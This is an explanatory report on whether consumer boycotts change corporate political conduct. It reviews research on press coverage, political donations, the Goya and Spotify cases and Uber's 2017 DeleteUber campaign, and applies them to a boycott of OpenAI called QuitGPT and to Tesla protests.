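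The average number of such releases rose from 2.4 to 3.4 at the boycotted companies and fell slightly at the comparison companies. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate by 12%. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott, and the donations they reported were no larger than those in earlier releases, so the companies seem to have advertised their good works more often without becoming more generous.

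This is good evidence that executives notice a threat to their reputation, because companies don't normally increase that sort of publicity when nothing is wrong. It is less encouraging for campaigners, because if a boycott works through bad publicity, a company can respond with good publicity without changing its political conduct. A new charitable programme at OpenAI would fit this pattern and would not be a concession.

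### Whether politicians keep their distance

Mary-Hunter McDonnell, then at Georgetown University, and Timothy Werner of the University of Texas tested whether a boycott also makes politicians wary of a company by looking at donations from corporate political action committees (PACs). These PACs collect money from a company's managers and shareholders and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Each carries its company's name, so a politician who accepts its money can be linked to whatever the company is in trouble for.

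McDonnell and Werner paired 203 boycotted companies with 203 others in the same industries. They measured how each company's political donations changed from the quarter before the boycott to the quarter after, then subtracted the change at the comparison companies from the change at the boycotted ones to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as an approaching election. The boycotted companies' political action committees cut their giving by about 1.6%. Politicians also refunded a larger share of the money. That share rose by 1.6 percentage points, roughly doubling, though politicians still kept about 97 cents of every dollar.

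As with share prices, the effect depended on press coverage. McDonnell and Werner found no clear rise in refunds for the roughly 70% of boycotts that got a single article, but the refunded share rose by 3.4 percentage points for those that got two or more. If anything, refunds rose more at companies that gave in, perhaps because a concession confirms that the accusation was fair. Companies that put out press releases about their good works saw no significant rise, so an executive could reasonably choose to do that instead of conceding.

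The published version, *Blacklisted Businesses* (McDonnell and Werner, 2016), added two measures, government contracts and invitations to testify before Congress, and found that both fell after a boycott. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the lost contracts were worth roughly $167 million in one quarter. This suggests that a boycott can reduce a company's sales even if its ordinary customers stay, because the government is also a customer.

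The opposite happened with OpenAI, at least at first. The Pentagon signed its agreement with the company about four weeks into the boycott. McDonnell said in the same interview that the refunds came mainly from Democrats, and she suggested that Republicans have less to fear from being seen with business. QuitGPT objects to OpenAI's closeness to a Republican administration, which has little reason to be embarrassed by that complaint. Objections from Trump's opponents are even less likely to make MAGA Inc. return the Brockmans' money.

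Politicians can also take the company's side or join a boycott themselves. The boycott researchers writing in Fortune (2016) were alarmed when Breitbart, a news site allied with Trump, called for a boycott of the cereal maker Kellogg's shortly after his election. They argued that Breitbart was using the president-elect's power to harass a company, and noted that Trump had called for boycotts of Macy's, Starbucks and Apple during the campaign. An executive in that position has to consider what the government might do if the company gives in, as Disney had to when Carr threatened its licences.

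Democrats and state legislators are a more promising audience for QuitGPT. The students who held the August sit-in in Washington were trying to make senators embarrassed to accept OpenAI's support, the effect McDonnell and Werner describe.

There is very little evidence about boycotts over political donations. Only one of the 213 boycotts that McDonnell and Werner found was about a company's political activity. It may have been the 1994 boycott of Chevron by Latino activists, which King mentions. Chevron had given money to a politician who supported a ballot measure to bar undocumented immigrants from state health services. McDonnell and Werner expected that boycotts aimed directly at donations would have much larger effects than the ones they measured. That is plausible, but one case is too few to confirm it.

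McDonnell also expected boycotted companies to move their political spending out of sight. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she and Werner were investigating whether companies turn to lobbying, and whether managers give more of their own money when the company's PAC gives less. If managers do, their personal giving is partly a way around a boycott. QuitGPT already targets personal giving, but some political nonprofits do not have to name their donors, so Brockman could appear to meet the campaign's first demand while giving through one of them.

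### Boycotts since social media

Most of this research covers a time when campaigns needed newspapers to reach a national audience. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* points out that social media has made it easier to express and coordinate anger at a company. That should help any one campaign, but it also helps the others competing with it for attention. King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that activism against companies may be losing its effect because the public can't follow all of it, and that a company might do better to "wait it out". UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) likewise argues that overuse is weakening boycotts, which hurts outsiders most because they can't afford lobbyists or large donations.

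The Institute for Policy Research also reports that the boycotts with the most coverage usually have one well-known target. Bregman wants QuitGPT to have a single target because that is easier for customers to act on, and King's research suggests that a single target is also easier to keep in the news.

Newer studies have better data on customer behavior. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, studied card payments and shop visits at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that shoppers rarely changed their habits after media coverage, and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have more power over a company. This agrees with King, though a weekly trip to a familiar shop is probably harder to give up than a subscription with several close substitutes.

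Boycotts do sometimes take away enough business to hurt a company. South Koreans began boycotting Namyang, one of the country's largest dairy companies, in 2013 after learning that it had abused small wholesalers. Kim and Kim (2025) estimate that the boycott cut Namyang's sales by 7.9%, or about 8.1 million litres, over the next 12 months. Namyang limited the damage by lowering its prices aggressively, and an AI company could do the same with a cheaper plan.

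Investors now also get some information from social media. *Ideology-Driven Social Media Opinions and Market Responses to Polarizing Boycotts* (Li, 2025) examines whether the politics of people who post about shares affects how the market reacts to a divisive boycott. If it does, a company's political supporters could steady its share price. Wang, Kim and Kim, and Li all studied customers or investors, not which companies concede, so King's finding about concessions is still based on boycotts that ended around the time Facebook began.

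### Tracing the chain

Together, these studies describe a sequence in which a campaign gets coverage, the coverage worries staff, partners or politicians, and their worry leads executives to make a concession. Each step should leave evidence that someone studying a particular company could check.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign gets coverage | Articles about the boycott itself, over weeks or months | Reporters cover the company's conduct and barely mention the boycott |
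| Coverage worries staff | Internal petitions, resignations or hostile staff meetings that refer to the public criticism | Staff objected before the campaign began |
| Coverage worries partners | Suppliers, advertisers or business customers pause deals or criticise the company | Partners sign new deals as usual |
| Coverage worries politicians | Returned donations, fewer invitations to testify, lost contracts | New contracts, or praise for standing firm |
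| Their worry leads to a concession | Executives change course soon after the complaints, before they have reliable figures on lost customers | Executives act only after a measured fall in revenue |

The timing of a company's reversal is the most useful clue to whether publicity or lost sales caused it. GoDaddy reversed itself after a day, which was too soon for lost customers to have done much harm but long enough for Wales and Huh to embarrass it in public. Timing is less helpful in a subscription business, where managers can watch cancellations hour by hour. Disney may have known by 22 September roughly how many subscribers it was losing, so its quick decision fits either explanation.

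The evidence is weakest for staff. King told Kellogg Insight that a media spectacle can damage a company's culture and recruitment, but neither he nor McDonnell and Werner measured what employees did. The best evidence comes from individual companies. Uber employees confronted Kalanick at a staff meeting, and OpenAI staff had their own objections to the Pentagon deal. But employees may object to a donation or contract they read about in the news whether or not customers are boycotting.

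## The view that boycotts move customers and leave politics unchanged

Sceptics accept that a boycott can change where people shop for a while, but doubt that it changes what companies do politically. They expect many of the customers who leave to return and others to start buying in support of the company, and they think a company that wants something from the government will keep seeking its favour despite a boycott. Much of their evidence comes from marketing researchers, who have the purchase records that King and his colleagues lacked.

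### What happened to Goya's sales

On 9 July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters replied with a buycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu measured the combined effect in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022). They used the shopping records of 33,486 American households that had bought a Goya product in 2019 or 2020, and adjusted for the season, holidays, price changes and the pandemic's effect on grocery sales.

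Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. They also rose at first in heavily Democratic counties, by 9.2%, but SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect there outlasted the buycott and continued for up to eight weeks. Latino households, Goya's core customers, bought about as much as before. News coverage would have led readers to expect sales to fall. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott.

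Only about 7% of American households bought Goya regularly, so few people could boycott it, while any shopper could buy a can of beans in support. Some Goya products were also harder to replace than others. Food Dive reports that sales of Goya's canned beans fell in Democratic counties, but that sales of its adobo seasoning, which has fewer competitors, held fairly steady. ChatGPT should be easier to boycott because it has far more customers who could leave and its rivals are close substitutes.

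Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in a comment on the study, doubt that the whole increase was political. Unanue had announced a large gift to food banks at the same event, and donors raised $300,000 online to buy Goya products for charity. Trump and his daughter Ivanka also posed with the products, which may have worked like a celebrity advertisement. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Spilling More Beans on Political Consumerism*, replied that advertising would probably have raised sales for longer, and that the gap between Republican and Democratic counties appeared only in those weeks.

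In the same reply, Liaukonytė and her colleagues examined Spotify, whose subscription business is closer to ChatGPT's. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young had his songs removed from Spotify because of COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and many people called on subscribers to cancel. Card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans showed no effect over the next eight weeks, with paid subscriptions growing as fast as before. Posts about the boycott died off within two weeks. Some users may have stayed because leaving meant losing their playlists. A subscription doesn't always protect a company, though. Disney's subscribers had less to lose, and they canceled in large numbers during the Kimmel dispute.

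People who join a boycott often stop. Lasarov, Hoffmann and Orth (2021), in *Vanishing Boycott Impetus*, describe a "heat-up" phase, in which people join out of anger and a wish to feel good about themselves, and a "cool-down" phase, in which they think more about whether the boycott is working and what they give up by taking part. They cite one earlier boycott in which sales were back to normal after eight months and another that people kept up for over a year. By this account, QuitGPT would have had the most trouble keeping people in the months after the Pentagon deal, once the anger had passed and OpenAI had still not met the boycott's demands.

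Changes in people's opinions of companies fade in a similar way. Endres, Panagopoulos and Green (2020) studied weekly ratings of companies that Trump had criticised on Twitter and found that Republicans' and Democrats' views usually shifted at once and settled down after a few months.

### Why large brands lose more

Whether new customers can replace the ones who leave depends partly on the company's market share. *Should Your Brand Pick a Side?* (Hydock, Paharia and Blair, 2021) summarises a model and experiments first published in 2020. A company that takes a political side loses some customers who disagree and gains some non-customers who agree. A brand that dominates its market has many customers to lose and few non-customers to gain.

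They assume that half the public opposes the company's stance. Half of the customers who oppose it leave, and a quarter of the non-customers who support it join. The two-to-one ratio reflects their experiments, in which customers who disagreed were about twice as likely to leave as sympathetic non-customers were to switch to the brand. For a company with market share m, the change in market share is then:

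(1 − m) × ½ × ¼ − m × ½ × ½ = (1 − 3m) / 8

The result is zero when m is one third. A brand with 90% of the market falls to 69%, while one with 10% nearly doubles its share.

In one experiment, people chose between sneaker brands after reading that one had taken a stance on gun control. When that brand was large, the likelihood of choosing it fell from 61% to 47% if insiders called the stance sincere, and to 33% if they called it a marketing ploy. When it was small, the likelihood rose from 26% to 38% for a sincere stance and fell to 18% for a ploy. Another small brand gained customers even though 72% of participants opposed its position.

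Goya fits this pattern, because it had few regular customers and gained from a political fight. Another brand that took a political position also fits. Its sales rose by 28.4% on average across US counties, with changes ranging from a 12.7% fall to a 91.5% rise depending on how the county had voted, according to *Corporate Political Positioning and Sales* (2023).

OpenAI is in the opposite position. Bregman put ChatGPT's market share at 45% in early 2026, and at that size the formula predicts a fall to about 41%. The direction is more credible than the amount, since few boycotts persuade close to half of a company's critics to leave. The model also describes a brand that announces a position, whereas OpenAI never advertised the Brockmans' donations. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that sceptics can apply the Goya result to ChatGPT. Trump's supporters could subscribe in protest at QuitGPT,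 but many people who want a chatbot already use ChatGPT.

### The free-rider problem

*Political Consumerism* (2024) cites surveys in which between 30% and 50% of Americans said they had boycotted or buycotted a product in the past year. The Goya and Spotify figures suggest that people's statements about boycotts are a poor predictor of their purchases.

If OpenAI's executives stopped giving money to Trump, everyone who wanted that would be pleased, including people who had kept their subscriptions. Each of them therefore has a reason to let others cancel, which economists call free-riding. Each customer also accounts for so little of the company's business that one cancellation makes almost no difference. John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, call this the small-agent problem. Their puzzle is why boycotts happen at all when individuals seem to have so little motive to take part.

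Let p be the amount by which one cancellation raises the chance of a concession, B what the concession is worth to the subscriber, and c the cost of leaving. Someone who cares only about the result will cancel if

pB > c

If a subscriber would pay $100 to see the donations stop, and canceling raises the chance of that by 1 in 100,000, then the expected benefit of canceling (pB) is a tenth of a cent. Most people would want more than that for the ten seconds it takes to cancel.

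The usual reply is that people also boycott for reasons that don't depend on the result. Someone may not want to pay a company that they think is doing wrong, even if nobody else leaves and nothing changes, because they want to keep their own hands clean. If h is what that is worth to them, the condition becomes

pB + h > c

and h can easily exceed the trouble of switching to another chatbot. John and Klein classify people's motives for boycotting and build them into a model of this general kind, though theirs also follows how a boycott develops over time.

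The wish to avoid complicity in a company's conduct explains why people leave, but it also supports the sceptics' view. Cancelling satisfies a customer with this motive whether or not OpenAI ever learns the reason, so the customer has less need to sign a petition or talk to a reporter. If companies change in response to publicity, a quiet cancellation adds little pressure. QuitGPT's organisers partly address this by asking people to spread the word as well as cancel.

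Bregman advises making a boycott easy, which should bring in people who would never make a large sacrifice. But people who can easily switch chatbots can also easily switch back, so the campaign may have to persuade them again every time OpenAI releases a better model.

### What a government can offer

Sceptics argue that even a company that loses many customers may do better by staying close to the government. If QuitGPT caused 200,000 cancellations, as it claims, and all of them were for the $20-a-month plan, OpenAI lost $48 million a year, or about a quarter of 1% of its $20 billion in revenue.

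The possible gains from political influence are harder to estimate. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page about Leading the Future, says the super PAC's donors have tried to ban all state AI laws, win military contracts, speed up data-centre construction and secure legal immunity if their AI kills hundreds or thousands of people. This account comes from the donors' opponents, but if even the first claim is right, a company selling to customers in all 50 states could easily value a single set of national rules at more than $48 million a year.

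A government can punish companies as well as reward them, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The retailer Target had to choose between the government and some of its customers. It dropped its diversity policies after Trump attacked such programmes in the federal government. *How do you measure the effectiveness of a consumer boycott?* (Wong and Ritchey, 2025) reports that the company then faced a boycott over this. Musk is a more extreme example, since he stayed in politics even though Tesla lost many buyers over it.

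Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses game theory to show why the government's role matters to a boycott. Without a regulator, activists keep up a boycott in the hope that the company will regulate itself. With a regulator, the company regulates itself to head off official rules, and activists boycott to make those rules more likely. Part of a boycott's force then comes from the chance that the state will step in on the activists' side, which QuitGPT can't count on from the Trump administration.

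The argument works better against QuitGPT's demand that OpenAI refuse certain military uses than against its demand that executives stop donating. Refusing those uses would risk a quarrel with a powerful customer. An executive can stop donating without breaking any contract, although he might lose some goodwill. Companies don't always side with the government, as Disney showed when it brought Kimmel back. A company that ties itself closely to one party also has to expect the other to return to power at some point.

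### A subscription does not pay for the donation

Another objection applies to boycotting a company over an executive's personal giving. A subscriber's $20 goes to OpenAI, not to MAGA Inc., and Brockman receives no share of it as profit because OpenAI loses money. Cancelling doesn't take back the Brockmans' donations or directly stop the next one.

Subscriptions affect an executive's wealth through the value of his shares. Investors value the company partly on its revenue and growth, which subscriptions increase, and an executive who owns shares can sell them or borrow against them to fund a donation. The size of the effect depends on how much of the company he owns.

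Galloway estimated that each cancellation takes about $10,000 off OpenAI's value. A hypothetical executive who owned 1% of the company would therefore lose $100 per cancellation, or $20 million if 200,000 people cancelled. That is nearly as much as the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. But at the valuation Galloway used, the executive's shares would have been worth $8.5 billion, so he would lose only about a quarter of 1% of his stake and could keep giving as before.

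Other shareholders would lose $99 for every dollar Brockman lost, so a boycott is an inefficient way to punish him. It also gives those shareholders, including employees who own stock, a reason to ask him to stop. Staff did put pressure on Brockman, though not necessarily for that reason. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits them with his retreat.

Share prices can also fall when customers stay. Spotify's shares dropped by 12% around the time of the Rogan dispute, a loss of more than $2 billion in market value, although subscriptions kept growing. The press largely blamed the dispute. If that was right, investors were reacting to the news itself, and an executive's wealth may depend more on news coverage than on cancellations. But OpenAI's shares, unlike Spotify's, had no daily market price when QuitGPT began.

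Customers may not care much whether a political donation came from a company or from one of its executives. In four experiments, Panagopoulos et al. (2020) found that people ordinarily don't know which party a retailer supports, but that once they learn, their own party loyalties affect which retailer they choose. The experiments were about corporate donations, though, and people might react less strongly to an executive's private ones.

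A boycott can also aim to make a company discipline an executive. Bronnenberg and Dubé argue that Goya's critics mainly wanted Unanue censured or dismissed, so sales are the wrong measure of their success. They point out that Goya's board voted to censure him some months later. But by then he had also publicly disputed the 2020 presidential election result, so the vote is weak evidence that the boycott worked.

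### Where the three views disagree

The three views disagree on four points, which the histories of Uber, Tesla, X and OpenAI can help to settle.

| Question | A narrow, easy boycott can work | Publicity, staff and politicians matter more | Politics stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many customers leave, and for how long? | Many, if leaving is easy and good substitutes exist | Perhaps few, but a small number can be enough if the press keeps reporting on them | Few, or many for a short time, and supporters may replace them |
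| Does a larger loss make a concession likelier? | Yes, above all at a company that needs to grow | Only slightly, because coverage matters more than the number who leave | No, as long as the government can offer or threaten more |
| Who causes the concession? | Customers, and investors who notice them leaving | Staff, business partners and politicians who dislike the publicity | Executives, for reasons of their own, when the concession costs them little |
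| Are AI companies more exposed than others? | Yes, because they lose money and their chatbots are easy to swap | Yes, if they depend on staff who could easily work elsewhere | No, because they want contracts and favourable laws from the government |

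## Uber in 2017: few accounts lost and a concession within a week

Uber's chief executive gave in to the DeleteUber campaign five days after the hashtag began to spread, when about one in 200 Uber users had deleted their accounts. The case is therefore most useful for judging whether a company must lose many users before it makes a concession, and who brings that concession about.

### From the airport strike to the resignation

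Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, joined President Trump's economic advisory council in December 2016, alongside the heads of Tesla, General Motors, PepsiCo and Disney. Quartz reports that Uber's users took little notice at the time.

On Friday 27 January 2017, Trump signed an executive order that barred citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries from entering the United States for 90 days and suspended refugee admissions. Protesters gathered at airports the next day. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance called on drivers to stop work at John F. Kennedy Airport from 6 to 7 that evening (Rahim, 2017, *Uber Is Making It Easier to Delete the App*).

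Uber kept running. Its New York account announced on Twitter that it had turned off surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, at the airport. Mediaite's *Uber CEO Steps Down from Trump Advisory Council Following #DeleteUber Efforts* (2017) reproduces the tweet, which also asked passengers to be patient about longer waits. Uber earned less from each ride than it could have with surge pricing, but people still accused it of profiting from the protest, as they probably would have if it had left surge pricing on. One Twitter user who accused Uber of trying to break the strike also mentioned Kalanick's seat on the council, and DeleteUber was soon trending. Kalanick could still leave the council after the strike, when it was too late to undo the pricing decision.

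On Sunday Uber's smaller rival Lyft promised $1 million over four years to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers had won a temporary stay of parts of the order the night before. Lyft said it stood "firmly against these actions", while Fortune (2017) noted that Uber's comments were more measured. Lyft's app had more downloads than Uber's that day for the first time. Anyone who chose Lyft because of its donation was taking part in a buycott as well as a boycott.

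Kalanick responded the same day, calling the order "unjust" and promising a $3 million fund to help Uber's drivers with legal costs, translation and lost earnings (Abril, *Uber and Lyft Made Big Promises During Trump's 2017 Travel Ban*, 2019). The fund was three times the size of Lyft's donation, but Kalanick kept his seat on the council. He tweeted that he would use the seat "to stand up for what's right" (Engadget, *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick leaves Trump's advisory council (updated)*, 2017).

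Uber's staff questioned its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, at a company meeting on Tuesday 31 January. The New York Times' *Uber CEO to Leave Trump Advisory Council After Criticism* (2017) reports that many of them thought the accusation of profiteering was unfair but were upset that he was still willing to advise Trump. At least two asked what it would take for him to quit the council. Some said that working at Uber now carried a stigma, and one asked him to name benefits of the job that would make up for it. Kalanick answered that engagement was the best way to bring about change. On Wednesday employees circulated a 25-page document called "Letters to Travis", describing how his position had affected them.

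On Thursday 2 February Kalanick told staff by email that he had spoken to Trump and was leaving the council, which was due to hold its first White House meeting the next day.

### How many customers left

About 200,000 customers had deleted their accounts by then, according to The New York Times. In *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest*, Shen (2017) set this against the roughly 40 million people who, by Kalanick's count the previous October, used Uber each month:

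200,000 ÷ 40,000,000 = 0.5%

As Shen points out, the true percentage could be lower, because Uber may have gained users since October and some of the deleted accounts may have been inactive. But it could also be higher among Americans, because the 40 million users were spread around the world and the quarrel was about American politics. If half of Uber's users were American and Americans made all the deletions, 1% of American users left.

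The count also misses anyone who removed the app from a phone or stopped opening it. Two years later, when Uber was about to sell shares to the public, Uber (2019) told investors in its prospectus that "hundreds of thousands of consumers stopped using the Uber platform within days", a vaguer but possibly larger number. Even half a million people would have been only 1.25% of its users. Uber probably didn't understate how many people left, because investors can sue a company over past trouble it leaves out of the risk section of a prospectus.

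Lyft's lead in downloads shows how many people were trying an alternative, but it is a poor measure of Uber's losses because most people who wanted Uber already had the app.

### Trips and market share

Uber's loss of business is harder to estimate. In March 2017 Rachel Holt, who ran Uber in the United States and Canada, told reporters that in its "most mature country" the company had grown faster in the first ten weeks of 2017 than in the same weeks of 2016. About six of those weeks came after the hashtag began. Marinova (2017), in *Despite All Its Scandals Uber Says It's Growing at a Record Rate*, reports that Holt gave no growth figures. Uber also badly needed good news, because two senior executives had resigned that week. Still, Holt would have had difficulty making that claim if the boycott had substantially cut American trips.

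Uber wrote in its prospectus, however, that "adverse publicity events" had significantly affected its "category position" (roughly, its market share) in the United States and Canada over 2017 as a whole. The decline slowed in 2018, but Uber was still losing share in most of the regions where it operated, partly because rivals offered heavy discounts.

Donnelly, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts Uber's share of the US market at 78% in early 2017 and 67% in February 2019. Quartz's *Lyft says it nearly doubled its market share since 2016* reports Lyft's claim that its own share rose from 22% at the end of 2016 to 39% in December 2018. The 39% is probably too high, since adding it to Uber's 67% gives more than 100%. FreightWaves' *Lyft the first unicorn to file an IPO in 2019* (2019) cites an outside estimate of 28.9% for Lyft.

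Uber could lose market share and still grow, because the market was growing. For example, if the number of rides in the United States had doubled in the two years that Uber's share fell from 78% to 67%, Uber would have provided 72% more rides at the end than at the start (2 × 67 ÷ 78 = 1.72). So Holt's claim and the prospectus can both be true.

Most of the lost share probably had little to do with the travel ban. In February 2017 a former engineer published a blog post about sexual harassment at Uber, which set off a second round of DeleteUber. Uber then faced a video of Kalanick berating a driver, a lawsuit by the self-driving car company Waymo and investigations into software that it had allegedly used to evade the authorities. Lyft was also spending heavily to attract riders, and it spent more than $800 million on sales and marketing in 2018. If only 0.5% or 1% of users left, that can't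 explain a fall of 11 percentage points unless many more people stopped using Uber without deleting their accounts.

Some of the customers who switched seem to have stayed with Lyft. The investment firm Goodwater Capital credits the ACLU donation with an almost immediate 7% rise in Lyft's users, and found that people who joined in February 2017 were unusually loyal. This is some evidence against the idea that boycotters return once their anger passes, at least when a rival offers the same service at a similar price. Lyft encouraged that reading in 2019, when it told investors that many users were loyal because of its "values, brand and commitment to social responsibility", according to BloombergQuint's *Lyft Wants Investors to Know It's the 'Better Boyfriend'*.

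### Why Kalanick left the council

In his email to employees, which Shen (2017) reprints in *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Leaves President Trump's Advisory Council*, Kalanick wrote that "your questions and stories on Tuesday, along with what I heard from drivers" had kept him resilient. He didn't mention deleted accounts. Some news reports, including DW's *Uber CEO quits Trump team* (2017) and The Next Web's *Uber's CEO is quitting Trump's advisory council* (2017), also attribute his exit to staff. Shen's article on the deletions instead describes him as leaving "under pressure from angry users". The email is weak evidence of why he left, since a chief executive writing to unhappy employees would thank them and not the customers who had deleted their accounts.

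The order of events suggests more strongly that pressure from staff led Kalanick to give up his seat on the council. By Sunday he knew that customers were leaving and that Lyft was gaining, and he responded with the driver fund while defending his seat. He was still defending it to his employees on Tuesday. He gave it up two days later, after they had rejected his answer in writing.

But the employees were upset partly because of the boycott. They told Kalanick that people outside the company looked down on them for working there, and that his closeness to Trump would make Uber look soulless. In his email he complained of a gap between "who people think we are, and who we actually are". This fits the view that companies respond to publicity because of its effect on staff better than it fits the view that they respond to lost sales.

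Staff anger without a boycott doesn't seem to have been enough at other companies. The New York Times reported that Facebook employees were frustrated that Peter Thiel, an investor who was advising Trump, still sat on their company's board. Google employees had also protested against the order. Kalanick, whose company customers were boycotting, was the first member to quit the council. Elon Musk stayed, arguing that members could influence Trump by engaging with him. The comparison covers only a handful of very different companies, but it suggests that DeleteUber added pressure that employees could not have applied alone.

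Drivers also put pressure on Uber. Many were immigrants, and the Independent Drivers Guild, which represented nearly 50,000 Uber drivers in New York, called on Kalanick to leave the council. Uber treated drivers as contractors, so they could easily switch to Lyft, and a shortage of drivers would have meant longer waits for the remaining customers. Protesters had also blocked Uber's headquarters in San Francisco, according to Business Insider's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick has quit Trump's business council*, and the taxi alliance had organised a protest at Uber's New York office for the day he resigned. The council's meeting on Friday set a deadline, and Kalanick's attendance would have produced new pictures of him with Trump at the White House.

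Kalanick gave up little by leaving the council. He had held the advisory role for less than two months, and Uber lost no contract or product. CFJC Today's *Uber chief quits Trump business council amid boycott calls* (2017) reports that Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, was also going to miss the meeting, because of a board meeting in California. A commentary in Fortune (2017) warned that Kalanick's decision could have consequences for years. He did risk some goodwill with a new president, but that risk was uncertain in February 2017, when his staff were already in revolt.

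Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017. Business Insider's *Uber says the #DeleteUber movement led to 'hundreds of thousands' of people* (2019) attributes his resignation to the whole series of scandals that year. DeleteUber may have weakened his position, but the January campaigners had objected to his work for Trump, which had ended four months before he resigned. His resignation therefore doesn't count as a concession to the political boycott.

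### What Uber gave Trump in 2024

Uber and Lyft told Abril in 2019 that they had kept their promises. Uber had paid for 65 attorneys, who gave drivers more than 500 consultations. It had also paid for flights home for drivers and their relatives. It would not disclose how many drivers it had helped or how much it had spent to cover their lost earnings. The ACLU said Lyft's money had supported more than 200 legal actions. Lyft had also raised $3 million for the ACLU and other charities by letting riders round up their fares.

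Uber's distance from Trump did not last. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) lists $1 million from Uber on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won his second election. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick, gave another $1 million of his own, a company spokesperson confirmed in Reuters' *Uber and its CEO donate $1 million each to Trump's inaugural fund*. It was his largest political donation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Uber and CEO latest tech company to contribute to Trump's inauguration*. Khosrowshahi was born in Tehran and had condemned the 2017 travel ban, according to The Daily Beast's *Uber and Its CEO Donate $2 Million to Donald Trump's Inauguration*.

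The committee's report has no entry for Lyft, but it doesn't list individual donors' employers, so it doesn't rule out private donations by Lyft executives.

The concession held in a narrow sense, since Kalanick never went back to the council. But $2 million for Trump's inauguration would hardly have satisfied people who deleted Uber because they wanted the company to keep away from him. NOTUS's *These Corporations Fought Trump in His First Term and Gave Big* found dozens of corporations and trade groups that had funded the inauguration, many of them after sharply criticising Trump, and used Uber as its first example. The sceptics' explanation fits this case well. Once the anger of 2017 had passed, Uber, which depends on government decisions about its drivers' employment status, had more to gain from the president's goodwill than from a reputation for opposing him.

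### Whether the concession needed a large loss

Kalanick gave in after Uber had lost a very small share of its customers, so a boycott can win a concession without a large loss of customers. The number of departures may still have mattered to him, since the total may be small because he gave in early. On 1 February Uber was still receiving so many requests to delete accounts that it had to automate a process employees had been handling one by one. Nobody at the company could have known when the requests would stop, so he may have been reacting to further losses he expected.

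Uber had an operating loss of $4 billion in 2017, so the case is also relevant to Bregman's claim that a company losing money is easier to influence. But neither the employees' complaints nor Kalanick's email was about money, so Uber's finances may have had little to do with his decision.

The ease of the concession probably mattered more than the number of accounts lost. Kalanick could end the dispute over his seat on Trump's advisory council with one phone call, without changing how Uber made money, whereas Musk stayed in politics even as Tesla lost a far larger share of its customers. Of QuitGPT's two demands, the one for an end to executives' political donations is closer to the demand that Kalanick leave the council.

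## Tesla from 2022 to 2026: large losses and an owner who stayed in politics

Tesla's losses from Elon Musk's politics were far larger than Uber's loss of 0.5% of its users, and Musk later spent more on the 2026 midterm elections than he had on electing Trump in 2024. Between those elections, he ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's programme for cutting federal agencies, for a few months. The protests against Tesla began while he was there.

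### The Tesla Takedown protests

Tesla Takedown had no central organisation. WBHM's *Hundreds of anti-Musk protests are planned at Tesla locations worldwide this weekend* reports that, by the campaign's own account, thousands of local groups and individuals were behind it. They picketed Tesla showrooms and asked people to sell their Tesla cars and shares. They argued that Musk was using "the fortune he built at Tesla" to damage American democracy, and they wanted to reduce that fortune.

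The campaign's biggest day was 29 March 2025. Organisers hoped for 500 protests worldwide and, according to the participant's newsletter *Join a Tesla protest this Saturday*, were trying to reach every Tesla location in the United States. The congresswoman Jasmine Crockett and the actors Alex Winter and John Cusack had joined an online recruiting call. After the protests, the organisers told Michigan Public (2025) that at least 253 cities had taken part. Common Dreams (2025) reported tens of thousands of protesters in over 200 places, including some in Australia, New Zealand, Finland and more than 30 US states. The number of protests was probably below 500, though some cities may have had several.

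Other people were vandalising Teslas in the same months. The organisers said they opposed "violence, vandalism, and destruction of property", and KQED (2025) reports that Crockett and others stressed beforehand that the March protests had to stay peaceful. Early that Saturday a fire destroyed seven Teslas in north-western Germany, and police did not know at first whether it was connected to the campaign. Musk told the vandals to "stop acting psycho". Trump and his attorney general, Pam Bondi, called them terrorists, and Common Dreams reports that federal agencies set up a task force on attacks against Tesla.

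The vandalism makes it harder to estimate what the protests achieved. People who feared that a new Tesla would be scratched or burned had a nonpolitical reason not to buy one, and sales figures don't separate them from people who objected to Musk.

### How the Yale researchers estimated the lost sales

Tesla's American sales had stopped growing long before protesters picketed its showrooms. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, four Yale researchers (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate how much of the slowdown was due to Musk. They bought records of every new electric and hybrid vehicle registered in the United States, by county and month, up to April 2025.

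Tesla also had ageing models and new competitors, so national sales alone can't show the effect of Musk's politics. The researchers therefore compared counties. If his politics were driving buyers away, Tesla should have done worse in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. They measured each county's politics by the Democrats' average share of the vote in 2020 and 2024, and counted new Teslas per 10,000 vehicles so that they could compare large and small counties. They chose October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, as the turning point. NBC polls suggest that opinion of him changed at about that time. Between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% to 92%, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%.

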